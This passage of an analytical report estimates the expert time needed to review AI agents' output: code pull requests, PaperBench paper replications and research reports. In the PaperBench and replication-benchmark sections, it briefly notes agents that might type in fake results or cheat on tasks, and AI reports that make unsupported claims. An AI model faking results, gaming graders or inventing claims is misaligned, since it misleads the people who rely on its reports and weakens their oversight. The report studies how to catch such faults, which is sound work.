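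The extra check on accepted work will also grow. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues could recheck every accepted deliverable because there were only about 25 across all six agents, judging by the published scores. At Fable 5.2's score, the same check would cover 99 deliverables for that model alone.

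## Code changes reviewed by software maintainers

In a study released in March 2026, METR asked maintainers of open-source projects to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the change themselves. A review-to-task ratio could be calculated from these two times, but METR has published neither. Other research from 2025 and 2026 reports many figures on code review, but most do not measure an expert's working time.

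### METR's 343 reviews

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues, such as bug reports, from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a fix, and an automated grader runs tests on it. METR wanted to know whether the projects would accept the fixes that pass. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, who reviewed 296 pull requests by agents and 47 by people. The human ones were the original fixes, which the projects had merged into their main code.

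METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each pull request, though they may have recognised some of the old human fixes. They worked in GitHub as usual and accepted each pull request or requested changes. They also gave a reason for any request, estimated how close the code was to mergeable, and entered the two times.

Those times would be unusually useful because the same expert supplied both for each change, but they would also have weaknesses. The maintainers estimated the writing time after reading a finished fix, and problems tend to look easier once one has seen the answer. That would make the task time too short and the ratio too high. The 343 pull requests also covered only 95 issues, so each issue came up three or four times on average. Later reviews of the same issue were probably faster, which would lower the ratio. METR found no sign that the repetition made maintainers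 stricter or more lenient, but it doesn't report checking whether their review times changed.

The verdicts were noisy. Maintainers accepted 68 percent of the human changes, about 32 of 47, although their projects had already merged all of them. With a sample this small, the true rate could be from about 55 to 80 percent. Maintainers rated about 85 percent of the human changes as at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable, so roughly half of the rejected changes were close to acceptable. METR attributes the disagreement partly to subjective standards at the last stage. The maintainers also judged each change without the project's usual automatic checks, and the change's author could not answer their comments.

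As in GDPval, a single review is weak evidence, and a second opinion doubles the review time.

METR divided each agent's acceptance rate by the 68 percent, so an agent whose changes maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests. Some broke other code or failed to solve the problem, and others were just badly written. The time horizon also depends heavily on how the changes are judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was about 50 minutes using the automated grader but about 8 minutes using the maintainers' decisions.

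Changes that passed the tests therefore still needed review, though passing could make the review shorter. Sonnet 4.5 was the newest of the five models in the study, and the agents had one attempt each with no feedback, so maintainers would probably accept a larger share of agents' changes now.

### Fix time in the study of August 2025

A smaller METR study does report times in minutes, but for repairing agents' code rather than reviewing it. METR had an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. Human maintainers had taken 20 minutes to four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time.

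METR's researchers then manually reviewed 15 of the agent's pull requests and found none that the projects could have merged without changes. Each had at least three of five kinds of fault: broken core functionality, inadequate tests, poor documentation, formatting errors and other code quality problems. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make each one mergeable, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests.

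This is fix time, which comes on top of review time because someone has to find the faults before anyone can repair them. If F is the fix time, the expert spends R + F in total, and giving the task to an agent saves time only if

R + F < H.

The task takes 78 minutes and the fix takes 42, so reviewing and fixing a change saves time only if the review takes less than 36 minutes, which is a review-to-task ratio below 0.46. The table does the same calculation for the changes that passed and failed the tests. The fix time for the failed changes follows from METR's two averages.

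| Agent's pull requests | Number | Fix time (minutes) | Fix time / task time | Time left for review (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | 4 | 26 | 0.33 | 52 |
| Failed the tests | 11 | 48 | 0.61 | 30 |
| All | 15 | 42 | 0.54 | 36 |

Review and repair times can overlap, because a maintainer may correct faults while reading. But their sum leaves out the time spent writing instructions for the agent and having a second person review the repaired code.

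METR describes the fix times as very rough. Its researchers estimated them by comparing the agent's code with the human version, and the original authors took no part. The 26-minute figure comes from only four pull requests. The 78-minute figure is an average for the whole set of issues. If the agent passed the tests mainly on the easier issues, fixing its code took more than a third of the time needed to resolve those issues from scratch.

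### How far the results carry over to a day's work

The human fixes in the March 2026 study changed about 17 lines on average, while those in the August 2025 study changed more than 500. For a small fix, the reviewer probably spends most of the time understanding the issue and the surrounding code, which takes about as long whether the fix has 10 lines or 30. Even if METR released its review times, they would describe small repairs.

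Reading takes up more of the review for a 500-line change than for a shorter one. If the change represents a day's work, the reviewer also has to check how its parts fit together. The ratio of review time to task time could fall at first as tasks get longer, because the time spent learning the problem is spread over more work, and then level off or rise. METR's two studies cannot settle this, because one has no published times and the other has no task longer than four hours.

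Line counts are also a poor guide to task time. The 500-line changes took 1.3 hours on average, a pace of at least 385 lines an hour, perhaps because much of each change was tests and documentation in a standard format. When the research group Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long code would take to write by hand, it told the models that a 500-line mechanical renaming is quick, while 60 lines of subtle logic can take a day.

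Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and estimated how long their merged changes would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8 percent of the contributors' working days produced changes that would have taken at least 24 hours, up from 2 percent a year earlier. If reviewing code took the same share of task time as reviewing office work in GDPval (0.27), checking 24 hours' worth of changes would take about six and a half hours. The estimates are uncertain, since the highest of the three models' figures for a typical pull request was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI has no data on how long the changes took to review.

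### Active time at work

*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes three measures of time that Meta records for each code change. The first is active review time, which is the time reviewers spend looking at the change on the review page. The second is all the time the change spends waiting for review or under review. The third is the time from publication until the change is closed, including the time its author spends on corrections.

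In a randomised trial in autumn 2024, Meta displayed AI-written fixes underneath reviewers' comments. The fixes were meant for the people who wrote the code, but reviewers stopped to check them too. Reviewers' active time rose by 6.7 percent, and time in review, which includes waiting, rose by 5.5 percent. Total time rose by 3 percent, which could have been chance. When Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens, the increase in active time shrank to 1.2 percent, which could also have been chance.

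Maddila and colleagues publish only these percentages, not how many minutes a change takes to review. For a half-hour review, 6.7 percent would be about two minutes.

Older figures are weekly totals. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites open-source developers who reported spending 6.4 hours a week on reviews, and a study at Google that found 3.2 hours. Calculating the time per change would also require the number of changes reviewed. At a hypothetical ten changes a week, 3.2 hours would be about 19 minutes per change.

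### Elapsed time and missing reviews

Most published "review times" for code are elapsed times. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups of about 240 pull requests each at Tata 1mg, an Indian healthcare company. The groups' mean review times ranged from 198 to 278 hours, while their medians ranged from 25 to 47 minutes. The changes averaged only 69 to 82 lines, too few to take 200 hours to read. A few pull requests left open for weeks or months could have produced such high means.

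The medians are more informative, because one reviewer's active time cannot exceed the elapsed time if the elapsed time covers the whole review. But Khare and colleagues found almost no correlation between the length of a change and its review time, which suggests that the elapsed time was mainly waiting.

Tata 1mg also sells the AI reviewer that the trial tested, which is a reason for caution about the reported time savings. Khare and colleagues explain an average with a hypothetical example in which a 10-line change takes 10 minutes to review and a 100-line change takes 50. The review time that the tool predicts for each change, such as 30 to 60 minutes for one of 59 lines, is an AI model's estimate rather than a measurement.

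The *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) from LinearB, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, uses a much larger sample of 8.1 million pull requests. It puts review time at under 3 hours for the best teams and over 24 hours for the slowest. LinearB's *2025 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2025) defines review time as the time from the first comment until the project merges the code. This includes nights and weekends but excludes the reviewer's reading before the first comment, which may be most of the work.

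*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the median time to merge agents' pull requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026. The time reviewers spent may have risen less, since pull requests may have waited in longer queues and the share merged without any review fell over the same period.

Elapsed time can also understate review time. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that projects merged 28 percent of them within a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, and reading that many in a minute means reading over 4,000 lines an hour. Some people presumably merged the code unread, but others may have read it in the agent's own interface before opening the pull request. The share merged within a minute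 was 43 percent for Codex and 0.1 percent for GitHub Copilot, a gap that probably reflects how each tool opens pull requests more than how carefully its users read. Dao and colleagues measure the "review effort" they predict by counting comments and reviews, not by time.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) finds no recorded review for 61 percent of about 33,600 agent pull requests. Other AI agents were the only reviewers of another 23 percent, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16 percent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that 79 percent of merged pull requests written by people together with AI received no outside review or comment. In *3100 Opinions*, however, the median project merged almost nothing without review. The samples differ, and projects that merge thousands of agent changes count for much more in a total across pull requests than in a median across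 projects.

Including unreviewed changes would understate how long a proper review takes, because the average would fall towards zero the more often people skipped reviews.

Meta has started to deliberately skip human review of some code changes. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code in an average human-submitted change rose by 106 percent in a year, and the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent. If both figures cover the same work, each developer now produces about three times as many lines, and reviewers would need about three times as many hours to read them at the same speed. The share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

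The company responded with an automated system that approves changes it rates as low-risk, many of them with no human review. The system has merged over 331,000 changes. Developers later reversed these a third as often as other changes, but the system selects the safest ones, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether it could handle the rest. Adams and colleagues also report a 35 percent shorter "review wall time", which includes waiting.

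### How reviewers treat AI code

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. About 65 percent said they initially trusted AI-written code less than human code, and 61 percent said they required more evidence before approving it. If part of a change remained uncertain, 44 percent said they would block an AI's pull request, compared with 19 percent for a person's.

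Some of the extra checks could take a long time. For AI code, 55 percent of respondents said they were most often satisfied by reasoning through critical cases themselves, compared with 29 percent for human code. They were also more likely to rewrite part of the AI code themselves to check difficult logic. For that part, the ratio of review time to task time approaches 1. Rahman and colleagues asked respondents to rank eight review activities by time but did not ask how many minutes they spent.

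The survey relied on self-reports, and the evidence from repositories is more mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code went through 11.8 percent more rounds of review than human-written code. But *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that human reviewers have been leaving fewer comments per thousand lines since early 2024, when they left about four on code written without AI. Fewer comments could mean better code or less careful reading.

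*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment that comes closer to measuring review time. In it, 32 software practitioners reviewed four Python files with some passages labelled as AI-generated. People had written all of the code, and different participants saw the same passages with and without the label, so any difference came from the label alone.

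Participants looked longer at code they believed an AI had written. Labelling one six-line passage as AI-written added about 5 seconds to the usual 15. The label added 15 seconds, or 60 percent, on a more complex 25-line passage, but made little difference on very simple code. Many participants said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in steps of the same length. Khojah and colleagues take this to mean that participants scanned it no more closely.

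Those seconds include only the time participants' eyes rested on the passage. The files were short, about 77 lines each, and participants had at most ten minutes per file. If the effect grows with complexity, as it did here, reviewers might spend many extra minutes on a large change. But they might also tire and start to skim, and a ten-minute session is too short to test that.

### Inspection rates and a 2,000-line change

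Without published minutes per change, review time can also be estimated by dividing the length of the change by a reading speed. Software engineers have studied these speeds since the 1970s in formal inspections, where reviewers read code to find defects. The speeds are for reading the code, not the agent's trace.

*The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (2020) reports review rates from one organisation's work logs. Peer inspection covered a little over 200 lines an hour and found 68 percent of the defects present. Programmers checking their own code covered over 700 lines an hour and found 14 percent. Speed is probably not the only reason for the gap, because people easily overlook their own mistakes.

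*Inspection and Test Process Integration Based on Explicit Test Prioritization Strategies* (2013) measured an inspection rate of about 630 lines an hour, counting blank lines and comments, when inspectors used checklists that directed them to certain parts of the code. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) derived a rate of 100 to 200 lines an hour from the usual rules for code inspection, which also limit a session to two hours.

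| Reading speed (lines per hour) | Basis | Time for 2,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | Recommended for formal inspection | 10 to 20 hours |
| Just over 200 | Measured, peer inspection | Just under 10 hours |
| About 630 | Measured, inspection with checklists | 3.2 hours |
| Over 700 | Measured, programmers checking their own code | Under 2.9 hours |

At 200 lines an hour, reviewing a 2,000-line change takes five two-hour sessions. Reading faster saves most of a day, but reviewers miss more errors. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* cites a 1991 experiment in which inspectors found errors in 3.7 percent of lines when reading 150 lines an hour, and in 0.8 percent at 750 lines an hour. At those rates, inspectors would find about 74 faulty lines in 2,000 lines of similar code at the slower speed and 16 at the faster one.

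These times are for one reader, but formal inspections use teams. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet errors, cites a study in which teams of four found 29 to 108 percent more errors than teams of three. If four people each spend ten hours on the code, the review takes 40 person-hours, a full working week for one person.

Comparing reading time with task time also requires an estimate of the task time. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* gives a writing speed of about 106 lines an hour, which covers coding but not design or testing. At that speed, 2,000 lines take 19 hours. At 385 lines an hour, the rate for METR's August 2025 tasks, they take 5.2 hours.

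| | Written at 106 lines an hour | Written at 385 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| **Read at 200 lines an hour** | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| **Read at 700 lines an hour** | 0.15 | 0.55 |

The ratios in the table vary more than tenfold for a change of the same length. Few maintainers would inspect routine code slowly enough to reach a ratio of 1.9. Maintainers most need to inspect slowly when code is difficult, but design and debugging then add hours to the task time, which lowers the ratio. The inspection rates come from code that people wrote, mostly before modern review tools existed. No comparable study has measured how many of an agent's mistakes a reviewer finds at each speed.

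## Replicated research papers in PaperBench

Grading takes far longer in PaperBench, a benchmark that OpenAI released in April 2025, than in GDPval or the Remote Labor Index. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports that an expert can take "tens of hours" to grade one attempt to replicate a machine learning paper. If that means 20 to 40 hours, grading takes 0.42 to 0.83 times the 48 hours that human researchers spent on the same kind of task. Both times are rough, and the researchers had not finished their replications in those 48 hours.

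PaperBench covers 20 papers from ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. An agent receives a paper and some clarifications from its authors, and has to write the code from scratch and rerun the experiments. It can browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. It submits a folder of code with a script that runs everything. OpenAI then runs the script on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed in.

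Each paper has a rubric, written with one of its authors, that divides the replication into smaller and smaller parts. The smallest parts are yes-or-no criteria, and the final score is a weighted average of the answers. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 criteria in total. The number per rubric ranges from 69 to 1,963, with a mean of 416 and a median of 192.

### What "tens of hours" implies

The phrase comes from preliminary experiments. Starace and colleagues don't report how many attempts the experts graded, how much the times varied or how they were recorded, so it is a range rather than a measured mean. Elsewhere they estimate that human grading costs $1,200 per paper, based on 12 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour, but they don't explain why this time is shorter than in the preliminary experiments.

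An average paper has 416 criteria, so a grader who takes 20 to 40 hours spends roughly three to six minutes on each, and one who takes 12 hours spends less than two. Those hours also include reading the paper, which leaves even less time per criterion. Starace and colleagues aimed for criteria that an expert who already knew the paper could check in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, an average paper would take 104 hours. The faster pace is plausible because neighbouring criteria often concern the same files, so a grader who has found the training code can check several criteria about it.

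Grading time probably depends a lot on the length of the rubric. At three to six minutes per criterion, the median rubric would take 9 to 18 hours, which might explain the 12-hour estimate. The shortest would take 3 to 7 hours and the longest 94 to 189. The longest probably takes less time than that, since 1,815 of its criteria are about whether the code ran some part of the experiments, and many of those checks must be nearly identical.

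### What the grader checks

PaperBench has three kinds of criterion, and each requires different files. The counts below are the sums of the figures that Starace and colleagues give for each paper.

| Kind of criterion | Number | Share | Files needed besides the documentation and the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written | 3,674 | 44% | Source code |
| Code runs | 4,076 | 49% | Source code, log of the run |
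| Results match | 566 | 7% | Log of the run, output files |

For the first kind, the grader reads how the paper describes a step, finds the code for that step and checks whether the two agree. One criterion requires the code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down to a whole number. This might take only three lines of code, but the grader first has to find them in a program that someone else wrote.

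For the second kind, the grader checks that the script starts the right experiment and that the log shows it finishing. A single criterion can cover every combination of model, dataset and training method in one of the paper's tables, so the grader has to check whether any are missing.

For the third kind, the grader opens the output files and compares them with the paper's findings. The results have to show the same trend, though the exact numbers can differ. One criterion requires that removing part of a forecasting method lowers the average score in every setup tested.

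Grading a PaperBench replication takes longer than giving an overall verdict, as in the Remote Labor Index, because the grader can't stop at the first fatal flaw. PaperBench gives partial credit, so when an experiment is broken, the grader still has to mark every criterion that doesn't depend on it. Marking a criterion as failed can also take longer than marking it as passed, because the grader has to be confident that the right code isn't anywhere in the folder instead of just finding it once.

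Graders can skip much of the work when a submission has no script, because it automatically fails every criterion of the second and third kinds, which make up 56 percent of the total. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main 2025 experiment with an overall score of 21 percent, scored 35 percent on written code but under 2 percent on each of the other two kinds. Its successors presumably produce many more results that a grader has to check, so submissions from better agents will probably take longer to grade.

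Much of the grading time thus goes to finding out how far an agent got. Starace and colleagues point out that a rubric could consist only of results criteria, since replication means matching the results. Each paper has about 28 of these, which would take 1.4 to 2.7 hours to grade at the same pace. Even with a few more hours to read the paper and check that the results are genuine, this would be a fraction of the time for the full rubric.

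### Human hours and agent hours

To compare agents with people, OpenAI recruited eight machine learning researchers who had or were working towards a PhD. Three people, working part-time, tried to replicate each of four papers. After a week, only the best of the three attempts continued. Three of these best attempts reached 48 hours, and they scored 41.4 percent on average.

Agents had at most 12 hours in the main experiment, and OpenAI also ran its o1 model for 36 hours. The table shows three possible grading times, each divided by 12 hours and by 36 hours.

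| Grading time | Human work (48 hours) | Agent limit (12 hours) | Long agent run (36 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 20 hours | 0.42 | 1.7 | 0.56 |
| 40 hours | 0.83 | 3.3 | 1.1 |

Only the column for human work approximates the ratio of review time to task time. The other columns show how quickly a backlog could form. If grading takes 40 hours, an agent running for 12 hours at a time produces work more than three times as fast as one expert can grade it, even if the expert works around the clock. The true imbalance was larger, because most of the models often stopped well before the time limit.

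The 48 hours are an imperfect measure of task time, mainly because the researchers had earned less than half of the full score by then. At the same rate, a complete replication would have taken about 116 hours, so 20 to 40 hours of grading would be 0.17 to 0.34 times as long as the task. This estimate is rough, since the researchers had scored 72 percent on the code criteria but 9 percent on the results. Most of the remaining work was getting experiments to run and produce the right numbers.

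The 48 hours include time when a researcher's computer ran experiments unattended, which makes the task time too long and the ratio of review time to task time too low. But the researchers could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, and the figure is based on the best of three people, both of which make the task time too short and the ratio too high. A ratio between 0.2 and 0.8 seems reasonable for criterion-by-criterion grading, and the published data don't support a narrower range.

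### The automated grader

OpenAI ran 646 attempts for PaperBench. Grading them all by hand, at 20 to 40 hours each, would have taken one person six to thirteen years of full-time work. Starace and colleagues instead built an automated grader that marks one criterion at a time. It receives the paper being replicated, the criterion and the relevant files, or only the ten most relevant files if the submission is too long. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, grading cost about $66 per submission, compared with $1,200 for 12 hours of an expert's time or $2,000 to $4,000 for 20 to 40 hours.

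To test it, they had people mark attempts at five papers and compared the answers. The grader's F1 score was 0.83. F1 combines two measures: precision, the share of the criteria passed by the grader that the experts also passed, and recall, the share of those passed by the experts that the grader also passed. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the experts and the grader each pass 100 criteria, and 83 of those criteria are the same, then precision, recall and F1 are all 0.83. Random marking scored an F1 of 0.49.

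The automated grader gave the same answer as the experts on 83 percent of criteria, or about 70 wrong answers in an average rubric. Some of these cancel out in the final score, when the grader wrongly passes one criterion and wrongly fails another. Its F1 was 0.94 on results, 0.82 on whether code ran and 0.72 on whether the code was correct. Experts probably spend the most time reading code, so the grader performed worst where it would save them the most time.

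Starace and colleagues treated the human marks as correct and did not report how often two experts agreed. Readers therefore cannot tell whether 0.83 is close to the best anyone could do.

Switching to o1, a more expensive model, hardly improved the grader, which then scored 0.84 and cost $830 per paper. Starace and colleagues also tried merging criteria, so that the grader gave one score to a whole group. On one test submission, this cut the cost by a factor of ten and made the grader only slightly less accurate, but it worked badly in some other cases. Human experts might save time in the same way, but nobody tested that.

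PaperBench Code-Dev is a version of the benchmark that skips running the code and grades only the code criteria. This reduces the cost of automated grading to about $10 per paper. But o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.48, so Code-Dev scores explain less than a quarter of the variation in full PaperBench scores. An expert would still have to mark about 184 criteria per paper, which would take 9 to 18 hours at three to six minutes each.

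Each rubric also took many tens of hours to write, over several weeks. Spread across the roughly 32 attempts per paper in 2025, that might add only a few hours per attempt. For a company that wants one paper replicated once, writing the rubric could take longer than grading with it.

### Later replication benchmarks

The prices above date from 2025, and newer models have lowered them only modestly. In *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026), grading all 20 papers with GPT-5.4 cost about $832, or $42 each, which still limited how often the researchers could repeat the full benchmark. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a small subset of the code-only version with the o3-mini grader.

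Experts give far fewer marks in other benchmarks. For *ReplicationBench* (2025), which uses astrophysics papers, ten of the papers' authors rated agents' traces on three short scales: whether the agent understood the task, how well it carried it out and whether it cheated. For *ReplicatorBench* (2026), which covers the social and behavioural sciences, three people with research experience marked each of 128 checkpoints. Their agreement was 0.591 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so marking a replication by checkpoints evidently still takes judgment.

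Experts agree even less when they rank whole attempts. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) gave agents an hour to recreate a single figure from a paper. They paid people who had a PhD or were working towards one £150 each time they ranked three or six attempts, which is £25 to £50 per attempt before bonuses. The researchers report the pay but not how long the ranking took. At a hypothetical £50 an hour, the fee would cover 30 to 60 minutes per attempt.

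Falck and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.30 between experts, which suggests that two experts put a given pair of attempts in the same order about 65 percent of the time. The automated grader and the experts agreed on about 60 percent of pairs. Both figures are probably lower than usual, because Falck and colleagues chose tasks on which two versions of their grader disagreed. The automated grader had ten minutes for each hour-long attempt. Falck and colleagues also used it on replications that took up to eight hours, but did not check those scores against experts, so its accuracy on longer work is unknown.

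In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) extended the PaperBench format from replication to new research. They asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, using rubrics that the original scientists had edited. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours to generate, an average of 14.4 hours each, and 63 hours to grade automatically, an average of 28 minutes each. The ratio of grading time to generation time was 0.03, but machines did both.

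Scientists also read some of the submissions. The automated grader matched all 41 of their judgments on whether the work had achieved its stated goal. That result is less impressive because no submission met every condition, so much of the agreement was probably about failures. The rubrics covered 75 percent of the scientists' criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the grader's assessments matched 64 percent of those. Lee and colleagues conclude that experts still have to judge scientific merit.

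*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest recent figure for expert time. Agents had six days to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues write that graders spend "days on the review", which limited the study to two papers. The graders had themselves spent months on the same questions. If one person had worked on a question for three months and reviewed the agent's paper in three days, the ratio of review time to task time would be about 0.05, much lower than in PaperBench even though the review was just as long.

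## Research reports and other open-ended research work

An expert who reviews a research report has to judge its argument and check its claims against their sources. Researchers have published thousands of criteria for judging AI-written reports but few figures on how long the judging takes. The closest figure is from the benchmark ProfBench, at 10 to 20 hours per task. That includes the time spent writing the task and its rubric, so judging one report took at most about seven hours and probably much less.

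### What ProfBench's 10 to 20 hours include

*ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) contains 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. The tasks were meant to be work that a professional might give a junior colleague, and to result in a report of several pages. One finance task is to write an investment memo on how an international vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other global health projects could do the same.

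Each task had one main author, who came up with the request, wrote 15 to 60 criteria with a justification for each, and then marked three AI-written reports against every criterion, with a brief reason for each mark. These three jobs together took 10 to 20 hours, and Wang and colleagues do not split the total in their account of the data collection. Reviewers with experience in the field also approved each stage, and they marked 41 percent of the criteria as needing improvement at some point. The 10 to 20 hours do not seem to include the reviewers' time.

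The dataset contains 7,347 marks, which is about 92 per task or 31 per report. If the authors had spent all their time marking, each report would have taken 3.3 to 6.7 hours. The true figure must be lower, because they also had to write and justify dozens of criteria, which is slow work.

As with PaperBench's rubrics, the writing time per report shrinks as experts judge more reports. If W is the time spent writing the task and rubric, J the time to judge one report and n the number of reports, the expert time per report is

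W/n + J.

The table takes the middle of the range, 15 hours for three reports, and tries three assumed values of J.

| Judging time per report (assumed) | Writing time left over | Hours per report if the expert judges 1 | If 10 | If 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 12 hours | 13 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2 hours | 9 hours | 11 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3 hours | 6 hours | 9 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

In every row, most of the expert's time on a single report goes into the rubric. A manager who needs only one memo reviewed would do better to read it without a rubric.

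One hour per report would allow two minutes per criterion, and three hours would allow six. Reading the report takes little of that time. When Wang and colleagues later had models write reports from supplied documents, those by OpenAI's o3 averaged about 4,200 characters, or roughly 700 words.

ProfBench's criteria are also quick to mark because most of the thinking has gone into writing them. One criterion for the vaccine memo is that the report "States that a breach of IFFIm's liquidity policy could negatively impact IFFIm's rating profile" (IFFIm is the fund). A grader only has to find that statement, since whoever wrote the rubric has already decided that it is true and relevant. When two more experts in the same field marked 1,127 of the answers again, agreement was very high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.912, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

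But experts can agree on every criterion and still miss a serious error. If the memo gives the wrong size for a bond issue and no criterion mentions bond sizes, the mistake doesn't lower the memo's score. An expert reviewing the memo for a client would have to look for such mistakes, so a full review probably takes longer than the marking in ProfBench.

The benchmark has no figure for how long the junior colleague would need, so it has no review-to-task ratio. If a memo took a hypothetical 20 hours to write, a review of one to three hours would give a ratio of 0.05 to 0.15.

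### Longer rubrics and fewer experts

Other benchmarks for research reports vary widely in how many criteria they use and who writes them.

| Benchmark | Criteria per report | Who writes the criteria | Time to mark one report at an assumed 2 minutes per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | 26 on average | Experts, for each task | 0.9 hours |
| ProfBench | 31 on average | Experts, for each task | 1.0 hours |
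| DEER | 101 | Experts, one list for all tasks | 3.4 hours |
| DRBench Pro | 306 on average | An AI model, from Wikipedia | 10.2 hours |

The average for ResearchRubrics, which has more than 2,500 criteria in total, comes from a comparison in *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026). DEER's own benchmark has 50 tasks, and an AI model scores each report from 1 to 10 on every item in a list that is the same for all tasks. Because the list is shared, experts also wrote guidance for each task on what a good report should contain. One expert drafted the guidance and another from the same field reviewed it.

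To test the automated grader, Han and colleagues had two experts rate each of 45 reports. The main text does not give the time these 90 ratings took. When the experts compared two reports, they put them in the same order 79 percent of the time.

The experts' guidance was more useful than the long list of criteria. Five AI graders given only the broad headings of the rubric agreed with the experts on 77 percent of pairs. Giving them all 101 items left agreement almost unchanged at 76 percent, and adding the guidance for each task raised it to 84 percent. If human graders respond similarly, spending an hour writing down what a good report on the subject must cover is more useful than spending it lengthening a general checklist.

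The scores also suggest why experts cannot review these reports at a glance. Systems scored relatively well on structure, formatting and style, but lower on the soundness of their analysis and on following the request. An expert can spot a corrupted video file in the Remote Labor Index within seconds, but has to follow the argument in a well-organised, properly referenced report to see that it is weak.

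Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) used no experts to write the rubrics for *DRBench Pro*. They collected linked Wikipedia articles around a starting topic and had Claude Opus 4.8 turn each link into a criterion that checks whether a report covers the relationship between the two linked subjects. This produced 44,102 criteria for 144 tasks. An AI grader then marked reports from 16 agents against these criteria, for a total of about 706,000 marks. A person spending one minute on each mark would need almost six years of full-time work.

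The automated marks agreed closely with human labels, with a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer) of 0.893. A rubric this long would be unusable without automated marking. But Huang and colleagues designed the benchmark to measure how much of the material on Wikipedia a report covers. A report could score well while drawing a foolish conclusion, and an original argument that is missing from Wikipedia would get no credit. An expert would still have to judge everything except coverage.

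### Checking 60 claims

Suppose that a report has 60 cited claims and that an expert needs three minutes per claim to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the report. Checking them all takes three hours. If judging the quality of the argument takes another one to three hours, the whole review takes four to six hours. These numbers are illustrative, as none of the sources here measured how long people take to check claims this way.

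Experts who marked up reports for DEER found about 7.2 separate claims per paragraph. At that rate, 60 claims would fill only eight or nine paragraphs, and a 40-paragraph report would contain around 290. If only half of those needed an outside source, checking them at three minutes each would take more than seven hours.

Many claims that need checking have no citation beside them. Han and colleagues illustrate this with a short passage about solar panels:

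1. The first sentence reports a laboratory efficiency above 45 percent and cites a source.
2. The second attributes the gain to layers of different materials. It has no citation, but it depends on the first sentence, so the same source should support it.
3. A later sentence predicts that solar farms will need less land, which also relies on the first source.
4. The last sentence maintains that the panels can survive a Category 4 hurricane, and nothing in the passage supports it.

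An expert who checks only the cited sentence would approve the passage without noticing the hurricane. To find the other three claims, the expert has to read every sentence and work out what it depends on, and the three minutes per claim do not include that work.

Checking claims source by source can save time. Suppose the 60 claims come from 20 documents, and two of the three minutes per claim go to opening the document and getting to know it. A reviewer who opens each document only once spends 40 minutes on that and 60 minutes comparing the claims, or 100 minutes instead of 180. Han and colleagues found a similar saving with an AI checker. Grouping the claims that cited the same page, up to 20 at a time, cut the cost by 73 percent and made the verdicts more accurate.

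Checking only a sample saves more time but can easily miss errors. If three of the 60 claims are false and the expert checks 15 at random, the probability of missing all three is

(45 × 44 × 43) / (60 × 59 × 58) = 0.41.

Checking the sample takes 45 minutes and has a 59 percent chance of catching at least one false claim. Raising that chance to 95 percent means checking 38 claims, which takes almost two hours. An expert can improve the odds of catching a harmful error by starting with the claims the conclusion depends on, because a wrong date in the background section probably does less harm than a wrong market size.

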